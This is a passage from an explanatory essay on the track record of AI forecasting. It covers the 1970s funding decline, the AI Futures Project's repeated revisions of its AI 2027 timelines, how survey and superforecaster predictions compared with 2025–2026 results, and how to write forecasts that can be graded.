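TWiT, a podcast network that interviewed Haigh, summarizes his view as a funding "frost" at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s while the wider field expanded. Haigh reports that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The researchers at those three universities were the most prominent in the field and lost the most. They also wrote many of its recollections, so their losses came to be seen as typical.

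That increase, about 23% a year, is hard to reconcile with a general collapse, but it doesn't show that AI held its position within computing. If the whole discipline had tripled in those five years, AI's share would have slipped slightly. Students could also join a society for a small fee, so membership is weak evidence of what a government thinks. Prizes are a better guide to the opinion of other computer scientists. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* points out that four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, were AI specialists. Two of them, Newell and Simon, won it in 1975, two years after Lighthill's report.

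Name changes are the hardest evidence to interpret. In his reply to Lighthill, Needham called "artificial intelligence" "a rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities and suggested forgetting it. Longuet-Higgins coined "cognitive science" in his own reply. The term fit a view he already held, since according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) he had always seen AI as a tool for understanding the brain, so he was not necessarily escaping a discredited name. A clearer case is the American society for machine translation and computational linguistics. In 1968, two years after the ALPAC report, it dropped "machine translation" from its name and kept "computational linguistics", which the committee had recommended funding.

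### How the money came back

Researchers also changed what they promised. Muehlhauser found that public forecasts of human-level AI became rare after about 1973. In his reply to Lighthill, Michie offered economic benefits from automatic assembly and chemical analysis, but gave no date for human-level AI. The Stanford Research Institute, which had built the robot Shakey, developed a program for the military that answered questions in English about Navy ships. By the late 1970s many researchers were building *expert systems*, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow problem. This approach was modeled on DENDRAL and was close to what Lighthill had recommended.

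Governments began funding AI heavily again about ten years after Lighthill's report. Japan started a national project on "fifth generation" computers in 1982, and other governments feared falling behind. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million over five years from government and industry, though only part of it was for AI, which the programme called "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems". The same year, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, which planned to spend about $1 billion over a decade. Its goals included a self-driving vehicle and a computer assistant that could talk with a fighter pilot. For the assistant, DARPA was again paying for much of what it had found missing in Harpy.

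Some people who had doubted AI changed their advice too. In October 1982 Needham, who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a review for the council that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Expert systems had given him better evidence, and Japan had given the government a reason to act. But AI researchers still had not fulfilled the promises of the 1960s, so the return of funding is poor evidence that they had become better forecasters. At a conference in 1984, Minsky and Roger Schank warned that excessive expectations would end in an "AI winter". It arrived within a few years, when the market for expert systems collapsed.

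## A forecast revised in public: the AI 2027 scenario

Unlike most AI researchers of the 1960s, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, has left an unusually full record of how its forecasts changed. Since publishing *AI 2027* in April 2025, it has issued new dates every few months, graded its own predictions and traced its members' views back to 2018. The two members with the longest records are Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland.

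### The story and its milestones

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows an invented company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over more and more of its research. The scenario has two endings, one in which people slow development down and one in which the race continues. In the race ending, AI outdoes the best human programmers in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year.

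The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, defines the superhuman coder milestone. The group later added a slightly easier one, the Automated Coder.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
| Automated Coder | Enough coding that an AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code |
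| Superhuman AI researcher | Enough research that a company would sooner rely on AIs alone than on the best human team without them |
| AGI ("top-expert-dominating AI") | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts |

Many people took the scenario seriously because of *What 2026 Looks Like*, an August 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges the essay almost entirely right but lists some misses. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not come.

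The blog's owner, Scott Alexander, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so this grade is not independent. The essay also had an easier subject, since it mostly extended existing trends, whereas the scenario does so for about two years and then describes AI rapidly improving itself. Kokotajlo has said the scenario felt more speculative to him than the essay did.

### Why the title said 2027

When the group began writing in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's pace roughly matched that median. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, and Alexander subtitled his launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the group did not add a note about their later medians to the scenario's opening page until November 2025,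 more than seven months after publication.

Critics objected that the title and web address advertised 2027, although the authors put most of their probability on later dates. A scenario has to be set in some year, but the critics were right, because far more people will remember a title than read a footnote about median forecasts.

The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking after each what would come next, and this may also have made its timeline too fast. Suppose a project has five steps, each most likely to take four months but averaging six because some steps overrun badly. A writer who gives every step its most likely length will have the project finish in 20 months, although such projects take 30 on average.

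### Objections to the model

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal. One version of the group's model extended a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. It put a lot of weight on the possibility that each doubling of that length would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, all the later ones together then take no more than 45 months, however many there are.

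The starting point therefore has very little effect on the arrival date. An AI that begins with tasks a thousand times shorter needs ten more doublings, which would add more than four years at a steady five months each. On the accelerating curve, needing twenty doublings instead of ten adds only 11 months. That is strange for an extrapolation from measured ability. Titotal also pointed out that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model.

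Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and promised changes. In July he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. His own median for a superhuman coder had been 2030, later than the 2027 and 2028 medians from the model's two versions, partly because he suspected the model contained mistakes that nobody had found yet.

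Other readers thought the model mainly formalized what its authors already believed. Kokotajlo had come close to admitting this in February 2025, when he said one of Lifland's arguments had moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028. According to AI Futures Project, he added that the argument probably convinced him because recent events had already shaped his intuitions. Such a model can still let people like titotal examine a forecaster's assumptions, but it gives someone who doubts those assumptions little reason to change her mind. Another complaint was that the scrutiny came after publication. Far more people read the scenario than the corrections, and an earlier review might have caught the errors.

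FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the group's research, published its own median forecast of about 2033 for the arrival of the superhuman coder. It thought AI companies might prioritize commercial products over automating their own research. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario as fiction and stressed that it required many uncertain events to happen in sequence. This is a strong argument against the exact story but a weaker one against the date, because a company could automate its coding by 2027 without the spies or politics in the scenario.

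### Eight years of medians

The table shows when Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI would have a 50% chance of having arrived. It leaves out their coding forecasts.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
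| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Some of the early entries are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance by 2040, and the group later guessed that this meant a median of about 2070. His date from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI. The April 2026 entries are calculated from the group's statement that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

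Both men spent years moving their dates earlier, then moved them later through 2025. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved about three and a half years later. The passing of a year would explain only about one of those years. He thought progress was "going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario", but that was not the main cause. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reported that a better model had moved the group's median for full coding automation three to five years later. This change came mostly from improvements in how the group modeled AI's contribution to AI research, and less from new evidence about the world.

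The group therefore lengthened its timeline largely because it had corrected a mistake. It deserves credit for publishing the correction, but its April 2025 model had been too fast even on the evidence available then.

### The headlines

Newspapers reported the new dates in January 2026. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors in the coverage. Several articles compared the old mode with newer medians and implied that the authors had been confident of 2027. Some also attributed the date on the group's website to Kokotajlo, although the site used Lifland's settings, which gave later dates.

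Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two to three years, so the reporters were right that his forecast had moved later. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

Kokotajlo does not seem to have lost his audience because of the coverage. According to the AI Futures Project site, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. An invitation to testify shows that politicians found him worth hearing, but it doesn't show that they found him accurate.

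### Grading the scenario by its pace

A detailed scenario, unlike a single date, lets forecasters compare the speed of real progress with the speed predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made this comparison in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A score of 1 means that a quantity is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. In the scenario, for example, the leading company's value rises from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI's valuation took until October to make the same climb, six months instead of two, so it grew at about a third of the predicted pace.

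Other results varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario predicted that scores on a standard programming test would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system scored 74.5%. Most of the descriptive predictions came true, including one that AI assistants able to order food or edit a spreadsheet would struggle to find users.

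Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at 65% of the pace in AI 2027. The result depended on the averaging method. Averaging within categories first gave 58% to 66%, whereas treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They based their headline figure on the first method, which gave lower results. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, had been more favorable in autumn 2025, when it found events about a month behind the scenario. Only six months had passed by then, so a one-month delay meant a pace of about 83%.

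The grade for coding progress depends on which prediction is used. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty graph the authors had shared. The graph is the fairer standard for judging what they told the public, since it was the only curve readers had. The model's path is more useful for deciding what to expect next.

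The rapid takeoff in AI 2027 fills the year 2027, so it begins 21 months after the scenario's publication and ends 33 months after. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those periods become about 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between December 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This assumes that everything in the scenario slows down equally. A critic objected that the average hid the most important number, AI's effect on the speed of software research. The forecasters themselves estimated that this effect was at only 17% of its predicted level. That figure is low partly because they had lowered their estimate of the effect at the start. The objection is still a good one, because this effect drives everything that happens in the scenario's 2027, and revenue and data centers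 could grow exactly on schedule without it.

By July 2026, overall progress looked more like 75% of the scenario's pace, and in August the group put it at 70% to 90%. The scenario describes China merging its AI companies' work, which had not happened. The group's largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind.

### Shorter again

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The length of tasks that new models could handle had kept growing quickly, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing how good one new model was, he also decided that an Automated Coder needed to handle tasks that take one year, not three. At four months per doubling, that judgment brings his date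 forward by about six months, a third of the total change. The milestone stayed the same, since he changed only his estimate of the test score it requires.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published full ranges for the Automated Coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
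| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's view of AI coding progress had probably changed very little. His median for the Automated Coder is slightly earlier than the 2030 he had given for a superhuman coder sixteen months before, but the Automated Coder is the easier milestone and ought to come sooner.

The group now preferred to forecast from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His full model gives an earlier date because it also includes AI speeding up the research that improves AI.

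The result is very sensitive to the first two guesses. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to about June 2027. If uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would be spring 2030.

Methods based on uplift, revenue and task length gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. The agreement is weaker support for those dates than it looks, because Kokotajlo used his judgment to choose the inputs for all three methods. The group acknowledged that its members could have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

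### As fast as is technically feasible

The August update also changed what the dates mean. The group would now forecast when each milestone would arrive if development went "as fast as is technically feasible". Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for regulation and other slowdowns, but some members had assumed they did not. The earlier medians therefore do not all rest on the same assumption.

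The change makes sense because a government deciding whether to restrain AI companies wants to know what will happen if it does nothing. A forecast that already includes the government's decision doesn't provide that information. The group also stated its condition in advance, which Herbert Simon did not do for his chess prediction.

But development never goes as fast as is technically feasible. Companies run safety tests, save money and wait for chips, so after almost any miss a defender could say that the forecast's condition had not been met. The group also campaigns for a slowdown, which would make its own forecast impossible to test.

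Readers who want an unconditional forecast have to add their own probability of a slowdown. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's 50% by November 2027, and sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, should put the chance at 35%. In November the group used the narrower wording "no substantial deliberate slowdown", under which a miss caused by a chip shortage would count against the forecast.

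### November 2026

The latest update, published on 10 November, returned the forecast to 2027, the year in the scenario's title. Lifland and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher that year, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030, at least two years later than his new date for the superhuman AI researcher.

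The main cause was a report on Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) explains that when the group reproduced the scenario with its model, AI reached that level of speedup only in about April 2027. On this measure, actual AI progress had gone from well behind the scenario to five months ahead of it.

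Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, a pace that high had less than a 4% chance. The group had replaced a model that was too fast with one that now looked too slow. It then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. That is the least trustworthy date in the update, because such an unlikely result may mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong, and the few remaining simulations can't show which. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

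Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. A published curve supports the figure of 1.9, although METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative assumptions. The 80% figure is a guess, and Anthropic had METR remove most of the material that would help assess it.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts METR's findings, which he had at first endorsed. He thinks Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive. One model implies that if this computing power had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. He also distrusts informal staff polls in which people reported working up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. A survey at OpenAI implies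 a gain of about 1.3 times.

His most important objection concerns the gap between a superhuman AI researcher and AGI. METR studied the automation of AI research, which provides little evidence about how quickly AGI would follow. People who expect a long wait often think that progress in other fields will depend on data that is slow to collect, and nothing in METR's report should change their minds. The objection therefore weakens the group's forecast for AGI but not its forecast for AI research.

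Tadepalli also finds people's reactions "suspiciously asymmetric", but this charge is less convincing against the AI Futures Project than against others, because the project had moved its dates later for most of 2025. Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite complaint, that people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

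In April 2025, AI 2027's authors could say that 2027 was only the most likely single year. They now say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive by the end of 2027. If the year ends without one, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, a forecast they considered more likely than not will have failed.

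## Forecasts overtaken by early arrival: sceptics, surveys and superforecasters

A forecast that AI will come late, or never, can be as wrong as *AI 2027* might be, but no passing date prompts anyone to check it. One exception is a claim by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and the best-known early critic of AI. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT. He replied that he had described the programs of 1965 and had never said that computers couldn't play good chess.

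Dreyfus's wording supports him, but he had also argued that good players notice promising moves without searching for them, in a way programs could not copy. Many readers reasonably took this as a forecast of slow progress. Deep Blue later won by searching far more positions than any person could. Dreyfus may therefore have been right about how people play chess but wrong about what a machine needs to beat them. He gave no date, so nobody can say how many years he was off by.

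### Eighteen months of forecasts

Recent forecasts are easier to grade because many are numerical. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026. Some of these forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, which Todd joined in August 2025.

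| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in spring 2026 |
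| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, but AI still passed the figures he had forecast for the end of 2026 a year early. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

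Dario Amodei's prediction about code fits that rule if it covers only Anthropic, where it came true about a year late. The same rule would have failed for a decade if applied to Elon Musk's promises about self-driving cars. Todd's ranking covers one period in which progress sped up, so anyone who habitually expects fast progress was bound to look good. The table's rows are also not independent. Better models raise both test scores and revenue, so the six underestimates are closer to one large mistake than to six separate ones.

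Todd's explanation of his own misses is a good example of one that changes the next forecast. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often put his numbers halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how test scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and keeps adding two points will expect 10% after three more steps, whereas one who keeps doubling will expect 32%. (Doubling has to stop before 100%, so the method fails near the top.)

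He reports that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. He may have overcorrected when he forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, a figure he now thinks could prove too high.

### A mathematics problem due in 2054

The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Todd, the median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

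On 8 September 2026, 21 months later, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, James Lighthill's field. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that the effort took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

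A median of 2054 still allows for a solution in 2026. If the yearly chance of a solution was constant, the chance of one within 21 months was about 4%. Suppose a rival theory had put that chance at 30%, and the two views had seemed equally likely in 2024. The early solution would then cut the probability that the researchers' view was right from 50% to about 12%, a bigger drop than the missed date caused in the earlier example of the fast and slow theories.

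Todd's forecast on this question was no better. He had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. A constant yearly chance with a median of 2054 gives almost exactly the same figure. He had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new insight.

Two objections to the result would not make the 2054 forecast more accurate. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". But the researchers were forecasting a solution to a problem of this kind, not the award of the prize. The other objection is that people have learned little from the proof. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) think it is correct, but its 166 pages are very hard to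 read, and James Maynard of Oxford said it had been difficult to extract any human understanding from them. This is very relevant to forecasts that AI would replace mathematicians, since explaining ideas is part of their work, but not to forecasts of when AI would solve the problem.

A fair assessment of the researchers' forecasts would cover every milestone they were asked about, including any that arrived late. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists other abilities that experts wrongly thought were years away, such as writing a high school history essay. Like Keenable's list of failed predictions, these examples show that large errors happen, but not how often.

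AI researchers had already been moving their dates earlier. Besides the 13-year change in the forecast for machines that do every task better than people, Grace and colleagues found that researchers' median date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. The revision was in the right direction, but a 48-year shift in one year is a reason not to put much trust in either date.

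### What the superforecasters and the panel did next

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on risks to humanity had also underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI's performance, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of about 10%, and experts about 25%.

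Superforecasters therefore did worse than experts both in the tournament and in Todd's comparison. They usually forecast geopolitics, and may have learned there that little change is a safe guess. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites earlier contests in which forecasters underestimated progress and AI experts underestimated it even more. Forecasters and experts have both tended to underestimate progress, but which group was further off has varied.

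LEAP could show whether people who miss short-range forecasts change their long-range ones. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), drew on 339 experts. They gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The score in September 2026 was 94%, already well above their figure for 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a spread from 30% to 81% in their estimates of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

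The panel made its AGI forecast in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics. It used a demanding definition of AGI, and the experts' median was 2050. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, the experts gave a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median, 2047.

The question that the Forecasting Research Institute repeated was about AI's impact on society by 2040, so these answers can't show whether anyone had changed their AGI date. It used a scale on which credit cards rank at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The superforecasters, who had the most to correct, moved about twice as far as the experts, though both changes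 were small.

A small change could be reasonable. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI to take decades, because she thinks the tests measure little of what AGI requires. If she held this view before the results came in, she can be wrong about every score without having a reason to change her AGI date. In the survey Epoch AI helped to analyze, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the 2025 results no better than those who expected it later.

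The LEAP experts' forecasts for software tasks are harder to defend in this way, because the near and distant dates concern the same measure. In April 2026 AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight hours in about September 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. The experts could have expected a slowdown, and medians from separate questions need not be consistent. Still, they seem to have followed the trend for eight months and then largely abandoned it. Superforecasters gave 2028, which fits better with their near-term forecast of 3.5 hours, so they did not give the latest date on every question.

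While the panel was still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. In less than three weeks, AI had achieved most of the growth the experts expected by December, though measurements of individual models arrive in jumps.

### Forecasts that were close

Some forecasts were close to the results. In the survey that Epoch AI helped to analyze, the 421 respondents forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the best system scored 40.7%. Several months later, Todd made a lower forecast for the end of 2026. The respondents also forecast 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and the result was 1.13. But they forecast only 60% on a test of computer use, where the actual score was 73%.

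AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were not typical forecasters. Some also answered after OpenAI's o3 model had raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Still, their year-ahead forecasts for several tests had only modest errors.

The same group overestimated the public's reaction. The median participant thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advances in technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

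Todd notes that he and most forecasters were also right to expect that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Anyone who expected AI to change the economy slowly has therefore been correct so far, even if they were badly wrong about mathematics.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thought that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists had predicted but useful only as fast as the pessimists had. The combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, which is evidence against his claim about usefulness. This growth is consistent with the GDP figures, because even $100 billion a year is only about 0.3% of the American economy. AI companies can therefore far exceed revenue forecasts without visibly affecting economic growth.

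### How sceptics responded

Events can quickly overtake some sceptics' predictions. In February 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's trend in task length was an S-curve about to level off. The same day, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend. Two models could not prove that the trend would never level off. But the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so early data fit many different ceilings about equally well. That is a good reason neither to extrapolate forever nor to announce where the ceiling is.

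Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's success in mathematics. Gary Marcus, one of the most prominent critics of current AI, had called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of new mathematical results from an unreleased model. The next day Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had disclosed almost nothing about how it got the results. He wanted to know the failure rate, the training method, and how the system had used Lean, a program that checks proofs.

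Those are fair scientific questions, but someone who had predicted the results could have asked them too, so asking them does not defend the earlier verdict. Marcus wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might only exploit the fact that computers can check proofs, "with no generality whatsoever". This moves the argument from whether AI can solve such problems to whether the ability carries over to other subjects.

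Marcus has argued for many years that neural networks need help from symbolic software. Lean is software of that kind, so it would be unfair to call his interest in it pure redefinition. But the predicted limit on mathematics no longer holds, and he should now be less confident about where the next one lies. He could restore some of the lost precision by naming a task outside mathematics and programming and saying what he would conclude if an AI completed it.

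Patel simply revised his forecast. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030.

Three researchers known for doubting forecasts of rapid upheaval are harder to classify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by what it can do. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. A reader who remembered only that two of them had called AI "normal technology" could think they had retreated.

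The earlier text does not support that reading. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, already counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies. That September, when many people were disappointed by GPT-5, they warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone who had come to agree with them because of the disappointment might not have understood their view. They declined to treat slow progress as support, so they can fairly say that fast progress does not refute them either. Few of the experts in Philip Tetlock's study were as even-handed about their own successes.

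Their emphasis has changed somewhat. They now plan to measure whether AI can automate AI research, a possibility they say they take seriously, though they disagree with most forecasts about it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. As evidence, they report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. They intend to repeat the test with newer models, and if the agents start passing, that will publicly disprove part of their case.

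Their main claim is harder to refute because it has no date. They could attribute a small economic effect in 2028 to slow institutions, and a large one to institutions adapting faster than usual. The evidence on GDP and employment favors them for now, but it also fits a theory in which large effects are two years away. To distinguish the two theories, they would have to say how large an effect, by what year, would contradict their own.

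## Writing a forecast whose failure will count

Optimists' forecasts are as hard to grade as sceptics'. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects dozens of recent statements, including Sam Altman's prediction that AGI will "probably get developed during this president's term". If that term ends in January 2029 with another impressive but uneven system, Altman and his critics can argue indefinitely about what he meant. Like Helen Toner, Taylor finds the term "AGI" less and less useful, and wants forecasters to describe something measurable.

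A forecaster who wants to learn from her misses can take five steps, the first four before she publishes:

1. Write the resolution criterion and the conditions.
2. Give a probability for every period, including "later or never".
3. Name earlier events that would change the forecast, and say by how much.
4. Appoint a judge with no stake in the result.
5. Publish the grade next to the original wording.

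### The criterion and the conditions

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, listed ten tasks on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. One of the harder tasks was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish.

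By August AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra announced that it had passed this test early. Several people replied that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper. She conceded in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the wording was ambiguous, because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. She could have found the problem in January by asking how she would grade an AI that proved an important theorem but wrote it up badly. Most milestones can be partly met in a similar way, and a forecaster can look for such cases before publishing.

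A judge also has to be able to observe whether a criterion has been met. Cotra defined near-full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. This definition is precise, but no company is likely to try it, so a judge would have to estimate the slowdown.

Forecasters should state their conditions in the same document as the forecast, with a probability for each. The conditions should be narrow, because forecasters could use one like the *AI 2027* team's "as fast as is technically feasible" to excuse almost any miss.

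### Probabilities for every period

*Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance, depending on the context. People can learn to use numbers instead. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training made geopolitical forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate, though this doesn't show that training helps people forecast events decades away.

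The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, makes predictions without probabilities, so its record is less informative. Each edition since 2018 has ended with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 33 of the 69 predictions graded so far were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% counting only the hits, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

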